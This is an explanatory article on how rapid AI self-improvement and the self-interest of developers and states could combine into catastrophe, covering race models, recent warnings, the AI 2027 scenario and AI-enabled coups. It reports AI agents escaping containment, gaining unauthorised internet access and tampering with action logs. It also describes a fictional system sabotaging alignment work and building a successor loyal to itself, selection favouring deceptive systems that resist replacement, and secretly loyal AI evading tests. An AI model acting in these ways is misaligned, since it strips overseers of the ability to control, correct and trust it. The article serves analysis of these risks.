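# Rapid AI self-improvement and human self-interest as a combined route to catastrophe

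## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do part or all of the work of building more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. One argument that AI could lead to catastrophe combines this process with the self-interest of the people and states in charge of it. If AI systems improve their successors faster than anyone can check the results, somebody has to decide to slow down. But the people able to decide that stand to gain money, rank or power from continuing, or fear what a rival will do if they stop. Rapid improvement and self-interest make each other more dangerous, because speed raises the reward for coming first and leaves less time to discover mistakes, while self-interest keeps people from slowing down to look for them.

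The catastrophe usually involves superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Much then depends on whether the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers or users intend. Developers can retrain or switch off a misaligned system of modest ability, but a misaligned superintelligence could lead to loss of control, a state in which no person or human institution can correct or stop an AI system.

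The other basic term, external cost, comes from economics. It means harm that a decision causes to people other than the one who makes it, as when a factory saves money by dumping its waste into a river that a town downstream drinks from.

With these terms the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems can take over much of AI research.
2. Progress then outruns the checks on it, such as testing, human oversight and law.
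3. Those in charge gain privately from going on and bear only part of the cost if it goes wrong.
4. So they go on past the point where a disinterested party would stop.
5. The result can be irreversible.

The combined risk is catastrophe that happens because fast self-improvement and human self-interest act together, and that would be much less likely if either were absent. The risk from AI alone is catastrophe that would follow from building superintelligence even if its builders were careful and cooperative.

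### The premises and the disputes over them

The first premise has the strongest support. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies claimed in an open letter that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and development (R&D). Analysts at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tested the letter's claims and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. But they judged that researchers understand much less about how far automation would speed up AI development and what risks it would bring.

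According to CSET, a centre for technology and security research at Georgetown University, nearly all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Most of the data is therefore held by firms with a private stake in what it shows. Experts at CSET's workshop on the subject disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios are, perhaps because so few of them can see inside the companies.

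Progress can outrun the checks on it only if automation speeds up research more than it speeds up checking. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a position paper, tries to estimate how much research output humans would have to supervise. AI systems could do some of the supervising, though Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. Secrecy could also weaken outside checks. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 of them expected companies or governments increasingly to keep systems with advanced coding or R&D abilities for internal use, out of public view. The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of AI companies. A sample of 25 is too small to tell whether the staff know more or have adopted their employers' enthusiasm.

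The step from the third premise to the fourth needs some care, because external costs alone do not make a developer go too far. AI research has external benefits too, since a company that helps to cure a disease collects only a small part of what the cure is worth. Let *b* be the developer's gain from one more round of improvement and *B* the gain to everyone, including the developer. Let *l* and *L* be the developer's loss and everyone's loss in a catastrophe, and *p* the probability that the round causes one. A purely self-interested developer continues while *b* > *p* × *l*, that is, while *p* is below *b*/*l*. A disinterested party continues while *p* is below *B*/*L*. The developer therefore goes too far only if its share of the gain, *b*/*B*, is larger than its share of the loss, *l*/*L*. To take invented numbers, a developer who collects a tenth of the gain and bears a hundredth of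 the loss will accept ten times the risk that a disinterested party would, so if the disinterested party stops at a 1% chance of catastrophe, this developer stops at 10%.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the condition is easy to meet, because the developer's life is only one of about eight billion at stake. But the developer may still not tolerate a high absolute risk. Someone who values their own life highly may stop at a very small *p*, even if a disinterested party would have stopped at an even smaller one. If a competitor will continue regardless, the developer gives up *b* by stopping and removes only part of the danger, or none of it.

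Irreversibility separates this argument from ordinary complaints about hasty companies. People can learn from most technological failures and use the lesson next time, but after losing control of AI they could not. The same could hold if one group of people gained a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Even without either outcome, speed makes errors harder to undo. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, such as how to handle new weapons of mass destruction.

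Critics dispute different premises. Some expect shortages of computing power or diminishing returns to slow self-improvement, so they doubt that progress will outpace the checks (premise 2), and some doubt that AI can take over the research at all (premise 1). Others think that developers would suffer more of the harm than premise 3 allows, since an accident could destroy their company or kill them. Evidence about whether profit and politics have weakened safety bears on premise 4. Advocates of racing dispute that premise on other grounds, arguing that a disinterested party would also continue if stopping meant that a worse actor would win.

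Two other groups are also alarmed, but for different reasons. The first believes that superintelligence is dangerous whatever its builders want. They see no need for premises 3 and 4, because they think careful builders would fail too. The second worries most about who controls superintelligence. For them, the irreversible outcome in premise 5 is a few people controlling a perfectly obedient system.

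### Four kinds of self-interest

In this argument, human self-interest means greed or any other private stake of developers, investors, officials or states that differs from the interest of everyone affected.

Profit is the clearest example. As Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out, companies gain by automating AI research before their competitors do, which gives them a reason to take humans out of the loop. A manager who finds that human review of experiments is delaying a release has a commercial motive to cut back on review.

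The prospect of personal power can motivate people whom money would not. Chan and colleagues warn that actors with secret or privileged access to the best systems could use them for targeted persuasion of key decision-makers. They also expect that automating state functions would reduce the number of people who must cooperate for someone to seize power. For instance, a head of government who replaced officials with AI systems would no longer have to fear officials refusing an order. This is a forecast of what such a person could do, whereas the commercial motive is already visible.

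The desire for rank is the wish to be ahead of rivals for its own sake. Rendall and colleagues quote the American president, Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Several companies can make money at once, but only one can be first, so a bargain that makes them all richer may still leave all but one dissatisfied.

National security is the motive people most readily admit to. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. An official who supports such a programme may sincerely want to protect the public. The interest is still private in the relevant sense, because the state weighs its own citizens' safety, while the risk also falls on everyone else.

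In practice these motives mix. Rendall and colleagues also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". This is a national-security reason for a policy that would also profit his company, and an outsider can hardly tell how much of the support for it comes from each motive.

### From Good's machine to a race between builders

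The older part of the argument concerns speed. Alan Turing speculated about self-improving machines in the early 1950s, and in 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its lasting form in a passage that Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

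Most of what Good meant by docility is now called alignment. In this passage, he doesn't discuss the builders' motives or the possibility that they are in a hurry or have competitors.

Later writers added competition to the argument. Rendall and colleagues cite several works, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which hold that a state or another actor could take over the world by reaching superintelligence first. Formal models of a race between developers also date from the 2010s. Governments that believe superintelligence offers such power have reason to compete for it, whether or not it does. Scholars of international relations call the resulting pattern a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself frighten its rivals into doing the same.

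Rendall and colleagues separate three dangers in a race for superintelligence: a country could lose the race, the race could set off a war, and humanity could lose control over AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third has no precedent. They connect loss of control with a race to the bottom, in which competitors each lower their safety standards because the others do or might. This connects the newer strand to Good's, because the pressure to skip safety work peaks when Good's condition needs the most attention. The race may be rather one-sided so far, however, as they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

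### The warning of September 2026

The paper by Chan and colleagues, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published on 28 September 2026, is the most prominent current statement of the argument's first half. Its 22 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek are also authors, as are two senior people at companies now automating their own research, which the paper warns about: Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

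Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use an improved system for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories. As AI systems get better and faster at R&D, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems that enlarge it further. Past technologies also had feedback loops, such as better chips running better tools for designing chips. In their account, AI differs because AI systems would do a larger share of the work of producing the next generation.

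They name three risks. The first is that AI capabilities grow faster than society can steer them or adapt. In cybersecurity, attack and defence might both move as fast as AI allows, but defence is harder in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time.

The second risk is loss of oversight and control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could then "poison" the development of its successors, or escape the environment its developers meant to keep it in. Chan and colleagues support the possibility of escape with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift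 message board, gained unauthorised internet access, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail, but much weaker evidence that a system could corrupt its successors, for which the paper gives no comparable case.

The third risk, the erosion of checks on power, links rapid AI progress to self-interest most strongly. Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only as long as none of them is vastly better than the rest at planning and acting. An intelligence explosion could end that balance, and might let a state turn a modest lead in military R&D or operations into a decisive one. In its summary, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation where Chan works, extends the claim to AI capabilities in general and adds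 that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict.

A small lead could become a large one. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another at the ordinary pace of progress. If the leader's progress then speeds up tenfold, and the follower's does so only six months later, the leader makes five years' worth of ordinary progress in those six months. A competitor who expects this has a strong reason to hurry, and a state that expects an enemy to gain such a lead has a reason to strike first.

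The case assumes that the follower cannot copy or steal the leader's advances. Chan and colleagues concede that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The case also depends on the type of intelligence explosion. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If it also required advances in chip-making and wider industry, more companies and countries would share that power. The claim about modest leads is therefore strongest for the software-driven explosion that Chan and colleagues focus on, and much weaker for the other types.

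Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that the pioneers call an explosion far from certain and list several things that could prevent it, including limits on computing power and slow training runs. They also accept that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so generally, which would give society more time. They base their recommendations to governments more on the stakes than on confidence in the forecast. They say little about self-interest beyond mentioning the competitive edge that automation would bring and the pressure to race, so premises 3 and 4 need support from elsewhere.

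Since then, the public argument has mostly been about whether superintelligence should be feared at all. Three days after the paper appeared, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded", according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Hinton, by contrast, joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI after Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, attacked his predictions, according to Constantin (2026) in *We're creating alien beings*.

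Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told a French newspaper that superintelligence is a science-fiction term, harmless as a topic behind the scenes but very harmful as the dominant discourse (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He also described the young company employees who raise the alarm as naive, often not really engineers, and eager for attention. That description hardly fits Hinton or Barto. His objection to the concept of superintelligence is more serious. If he is right, the routes to catastrophe that depend on superintelligence would be ruled out. The first premise would survive, since AI systems could take over much of AI research without becoming superintelligent. The worry that new capabilities arrive faster than defences against them would also remain.

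## The case that competition makes self-improvement catastrophic

A developer with no rivals could stop after each round of self-improvement and study what it had built. It would lose some revenue while it waited, but it would keep its customers. A developer with a rival three months behind has to finish its checks within three months or lose its lead. People who see competition as the main danger therefore argue that even developers who care about safety will take risks in a race that all of them would rather avoid.

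*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", which makes other risks such as misuse and misalignment more likely and more severe. On this view, the technical danger has other sources, and competition adds to it. For example, a developer in a hurry is less likely to find a flaw in its AI system.

### Where rivals save time

Testing is the easiest place for a competing company to start cutting. A company that shortens testing from a month to a week is certain to gain three weeks, and it loses only a chance of finding a fault that may not exist. Usually nothing goes wrong, and the shorter test becomes normal. A rival that still tests for a month then has to explain the delay to its investors.

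Safety research also competes with capability research for staff and computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In its illustrative figures, a company at full speed puts half its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. Quadrupling the safety share would make safety learning only 1.5 times as fast, so a company that feels competitive pressure can easily persuade itself that the computing power would do more good elsewhere.

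Competition also adds to the secrecy that weakens outside checks. Companies keep their methods private because publishing them would help rivals catch up. As a result, one company may not hear of a dangerous behaviour found at another until its own systems show it.

The largest saving comes from having AI systems do the research and other AI systems review it. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* explains why this could go wrong suddenly. People need help from AI to keep pace with advanced AI, and they can rely on that help only while they can catch and correct uncooperative behaviour. If they fall behind, they lose that help, and the loss of control becomes stable. The outcome isn't settled in advance, since a more advanced system would be better at building monitors as well as evading them. But a company that has shortened its tests, moved its safety staff to other work and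 shut out independent researchers has fewer ways to notice that it is falling behind.

### The squeeze on checking time

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. It can pause for at most three months before the rival catches up. That is generous at the ordinary pace of progress. Three months of development produce three months' worth of new capability, so the company can spend a month checking each month's worth.

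If AI systems do the research at ten times the usual pace, three months of development produce 30 months' worth of new capability, but a three-month lead still allows a pause of only three months. That leaves three days to check each month's worth of progress, or one day if the lead is only one month.

Three months is also an upper limit. If the rival is three months behind at the ordinary pace of progress but has the same AI systems doing its research, perhaps because it stole them, it also works at ten times that pace and closes the gap in about nine days.

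If AI also made checking ten times as fast, the company would be no worse off than before. Some checks, such as automated tests, probably would speed up a great deal, but others depend on people and institutions. Forethought compares faster technology to slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. At ten times the pace, it is as if people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

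Ordinary procedure causes the same problem on a smaller scale. American law requires the drug regulator to give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory committee meetings, which may have delayed the first Covid vaccines. If an AI regulator had to give the same notice while research ran at ten times the usual pace, companies would make five months' progress before the meeting began.

The length of real leads is a matter of judgement. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considers a leading company with two to nine months to use for safety work, or one to three years if the American government secures its lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers one to twelve months. It assumes that the developer leans towards proceeding and will accept a large risk of an AI takeover to improve its chances of winning, and it concludes that a safety plan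 with so few resources does not ensure a high degree of safety.

Self-improvement could also leave rivals the least time to react when the danger is greatest. In Gan's model, AI speeds up AI research, and going from automated programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. That share is a guess, but if danger rises with capability at all, acceleration concentrates much of it in the final months.

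### A vote in October 2027

The best-known story about this choice is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research with a series of systems called Agents. From early on, OpenBrain cites the danger of its research AI as a reason not to tell the public about it. By September 2027 its best system, Agent-4, is a superhuman AI researcher that runs much of the company from day to day and handles its cybersecurity. The project's roughly ten experienced alignment researchers rely on an older system, Agent-3, to monitor Agent-4, which is much cleverer.

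Monitoring is limited because the computing power it requires is expensive. If a company spends 1% of its computing power on monitoring, and the monitor uses a tenth as much as the system it watches, the company can check a tenth of what that system computes.

Researchers then find that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, as if Agent-4 had been using its abilities to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. After someone leaks the team's memo to the press, the government sets up a joint committee with the company. The safety team tells the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks. The chief executive proposes more safety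 training and better monitoring, so that work can continue at almost full speed.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings, each following a six-to-four vote. In the first, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. A few quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4. China later offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. By then DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" In 2030 the AI kills humanity with biological weapons.

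In the other ending, the committee slows down. OpenBrain cuts the links between the copies of Agent-4, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the copies contradicting one another and shuts them down. The replacement is easier to understand but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay, and regains an advantage only because the president shuts down the AI projects of the trailing American companies and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power.

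Most of the damage is done by the time the committee meets. OpenBrain has hardly anyone who could check Agent-4 in two months, and it depends on Agent-4 for research and security. Outsiders know nothing until the leak. OpenBrain also keeps finding reasons to continue. At first it can't risk stopping because its rival is close, and it still sees no need to stop after the rival drops back.

A story cannot show that a real committee would vote this way, and *AI 2027* describes much of its own as guesswork. It also says it is very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming, in which case there would be no vote. But the danger depends on the rival being close. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, puts two American competitors only one month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for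 the lead by early 2026.

AI Futures Project does not recommend the slowdown it described in 2025. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's new proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments acted decisively. The group has evidently stopped relying on a conscientious majority inside one company.

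### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the logic into a small mathematical model, which reached a journal three years later as *Racing to the precipice* (2016). It has four ingredients:

- *n*, the number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- *c*, a team's capability, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and μ.
- *s*, the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
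- *e*, enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe win.

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

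Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Skipping precautions rarely changes who wins when μ is 10, but nearly always does when μ is 0.1.

Start with the case in which nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. The teams are then in the same position, so look for a safety level *s* that all of them would choose. Each team wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, and consider what it gains and loses:

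1. It now beats any rival that would have been less than ε ahead. The probability that the best rival falls in that gap is ε/μ, however many teams there are.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Each extra win therefore brings a gain of *se*, and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
3. In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

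The team has no reason to change its safety level when gain and loss are equal, that is, when *se*/μ = 1/*n*. This gives

*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or *s* = 1 if μ is at least *ne*. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. If all the teams are more careful than this, each of them gains by cutting a corner, and if all are less careful, each gains by adding a precaution.

When μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses a safety level of one fifth, and the probability rises to 80%.

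This outcome is bad for every team. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With two teams and the same values of μ and *e*, each can expect 0.25, whereas each would get 0.5 if both chose complete safety. Neither team can secure that higher payoff alone, because if one commits to complete safety, the other does best by choosing a safety level of about 0.82. That raises its own expected payoff to 0.54 and lowers the careful team's to 0.33. The careful team then has a reason to cut its precautions too, and the two can keep cutting in response to each other until both are back at a safety level of one half.

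None of these teams is malicious. They know the exact risk, and they lose everything in a disaster. The model thus explains why developers would take too much risk even when they bear the harm themselves, which comparing private and social costs could not explain on its own.

### When information makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn about capabilities, which raises the risk. With μ and *e* both at 1, the probability of disaster for two teams rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or every team's. For five teams, it rises from 80% to 83%.

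The effect is larger when skill matters more. With two teams, μ = 2 and *e* = 1, ignorant teams choose complete safety, because cutting precautions doesn't benefit them on average. If all capabilities are public, the formula gives a 42% chance of disaster. Informed teams know when the race is close, and in a close race cutting precautions can change who wins.

In the public case, how cautious the leader can be also depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the runner-up. If the leader's safety level is above Δ/*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, the runner-up can cut its own precautions far enough to overtake and still prefer the result to a safe win by the leader. So the leader can go no higher than Δ/*e*. This limit is proportional to the lead and inversely proportional to the enmity, up to the maximum safety level of 1.

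When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. Adding competitors can then make the race safer if skill matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is unlikely to beat many others. In the other two cases, adding teams always increases the danger.

Real developers are between ignorance and full knowledge, because they can compare the systems that rivals release but not the ones they keep private. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise, so parties may disagree about who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can prevent the trust on which any agreement depends, so it would be rash to conclude from their model that developers should know less about one another.

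### What self-improvement does to the model

In this model, AI is the prize at the end of the race and doesn't help anyone run it. Self-improving AI does help during the race, which affects at least two of the model's quantities.

Rapid self-improvement probably raises enmity. If the first system can quickly improve itself until its owner has a decisive advantage, coming second is worse than losing a market. Doubling enmity (*e*) halves the safety level in the formula.

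But self-improvement may also raise μ, since it can turn a small lead into a large one, and a team far ahead can take precautions without losing its lead. Safety depends on μ divided by *e*, so increases in both can cancel out. Two teams face a 50% chance of disaster whether μ and *e* are both 0.5 or both 1.

However, the model measures μ relative to the progress a team gives up for complete safety. A month of human checking sets a developer back by a month's worth of progress at the ordinary pace, but by ten months' worth at ten times the pace. So if self-improvement makes both the gaps between teams and the progress lost to complete safety ten times as large, μ stays the same. If rivals copy or steal enough from one another that the gaps become only five times as large, μ falls by half. For two teams that start with μ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster then rises from 50% to 75%.

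Whether self-improvement makes the race more dangerous therefore depends on whether it widens leads faster than it increases the disadvantage of waiting, and on how much worse it makes losing the race. The model isn't enough to settle either question, but it suggests that the worst case is a fast explosion in which several developers stay close together, rather than one in which a single developer pulls far ahead.

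### What later models change

The model is limited because it assumes that teams choose once and can't respond to each other, that precautions always slow a team down, and that no regulator punishes anyone for skipping them. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

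*To regulate or not* (2019) turns the single choice into a race of many steps. Safety precautions use up resources at each step, and developers who skip them move faster. However, the risk falls only on the developer who ignores safety, so the model fits a company that might ruin itself in a scandal better than a catastrophe for everyone.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race of this kind on human players. Those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, much as weak teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model when each team knows only its own capability. Careful players were under heavy pressure, because always playing safe earned 59 points against another safe player but only 5.4 against an unsafe one. If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, unsafe play is the only equilibrium when its maximum risk is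 below about 52%, and safe play is the only one above about 92%. Between those levels, either can persist, depending on what players expect of each other. An idealised game is weak evidence about executives with billions at stake, though they would presumably fear falling behind at least as much.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a race with no finish line. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop. Safety knowledge advances at its own fixed speed, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger is low and pace themselves, without government intervention, if it is high. When they pace themselves, the leader waits while the other firm catches up. Once they are level near the limit of what is safe, both hold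 back until safety knowledge advances. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

This weakens the simplest version of the case, since the firms restrain themselves when the danger is greatest. But the firms in the model know how great the danger is, and real developers who underestimate it would race when they should hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on information. If a firm can hide its latest capabilities for a time, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can use knowledge of a rival only to decide when to gamble, since nobody gets a second move. When rivals can respond, each can also use that knowledge to reward the other's restraint. A model with responses seems closer to reality as long as the race lasts for years.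 In an intelligence explosion, rivals may have little time to respond, and the same delay would hide more progress. If progress is ten times faster than usual, a company that releases its systems two months after building them conceals what would normally be 20 months of progress.

In other models, the player with the highest score does not always win. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, a larger lead makes victory more likely but not certain. Players can also choose a moratorium, an option that matters most for governments.

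Of these models, only Gan's centres on AI that speeds up AI research. In it, three racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the computing power each could devote to capability research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. The extra time helps because safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without slowing the race, would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%.

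Gan also separates two motives. Each company bears only part of the harm it risks (the externality in premise 3), and the companies compete for first place. Removing the competition first would eliminate over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, but this share depends on which motive is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the competition accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

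These figures are illustrative rather than measured. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which had estimated it by judgement. Gan also set the speed of the race, by choosing the strength of the contest so that companies would put half of their computing power into research. The model therefore shows how much companies would have to care about coming first for a race at that speed to make sense, but not whether real companies care that much. The most robust lesson is probably that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies, because its rivals would slow down only partly in response.

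Gan also finds that if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan concedes that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### Selection among AI systems

Competition influences developers' choices, and a Darwinian argument holds that it could also shape the AI systems themselves, regardless of what any one developer wants.

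Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of copies, with or without genes. AI systems meet these conditions because companies build many versions, copy the successful designs and drop the rest. A system whose rule is never to get caught breaking the law has more options than one whose rule is never to break it. In a competitive market it will therefore tend to get better results, and more companies will copy it. The argument is that, over many rounds, competition favours systems that deceive, gain influence and resist replacement. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system's own traits at the expense of others, whether or not the system has any selfish intention.

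Self-improvement strengthens the argument in two ways. It shortens the time between an AI system and its improved successor, so selection that would take centuries in animals could take months. It also lets AI systems choose their successors' traits. A careful developer offers little protection, because if some companies build considerate systems and others build ruthless ones, the ruthless ones spread.

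The natural reply is that selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and people control much of the environment. Farmers, for example, have bred cattle for docility for thousands of years. If customers avoid AI systems that lie to them, courts fine the companies that sell such systems and regulators withdraw them, then honest systems will be copied more. Engineers can also change a trait on purpose in a single generation, rather than waiting for random mutation. The catastrophe argument also requires lasting competition among many varied systems, which might not exist if a few companies supplied nearly all of them or governments agreed on common limits.

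This reply works for traits that people can see. A farmer can tell which bull is dangerous and decline to breed from it. But if a company's tests miss a system's deception, the company will copy that system along with the honest ones, and may prefer it for its better results. Breeding for honesty therefore needs the careful, slow testing that a race discourages.

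## The case that the danger lies in who controls superintelligence

If the testing works and developers learn to build AI systems that reliably do what their owners want, loss of control becomes much less likely. Some researchers think a catastrophe could still follow, because an owner may want to rule over everyone else and an obedient superintelligence could make that possible. Forethought calls this danger "human takeover" and lists it separately from AI takeover.

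Self-interest plays a larger part here than in a race between careless developers, none of whom wants a disaster. Someone trying to seize power wants the outcome that everyone else would call a catastrophe, so warning them about it achieves nothing.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to produce the wealth the state spends. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this dependence spreads power through a society, because any of these people can refuse. In 1973, for instance, the American attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups, and whistleblowers make it harder for companies to hide what they do.

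A general who orders troops to surround parliament has to guess how many will obey. If robots have replaced the troops, the general only needs to know whose orders the robots follow. The public would also lose one way to resist, since a general strike has little effect when machines do the work. Governments that live on oil revenue often become less accountable to their citizens, and Davidson and colleagues expect something similar if governments can live on taxes from AI companies.

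The argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. No existing system can do all of this.

### Loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group could come to command such a workforce.

The most visible risk is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. In one example, an army facing a hostile power buys robots in a hurry. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when they conflict. In some situations the robots will therefore obey an illegal order, even if nobody plotted for this to happen. A head of state who is commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to demand obedience, and it is hard to specify when the robots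 should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and few people would want a weapon to decide between them.

AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to arrange this is an executive at a leading AI company. The executive would have the company's AI systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would do the same to theirs. Eventually, a version that passes every security test would control the army's drones.

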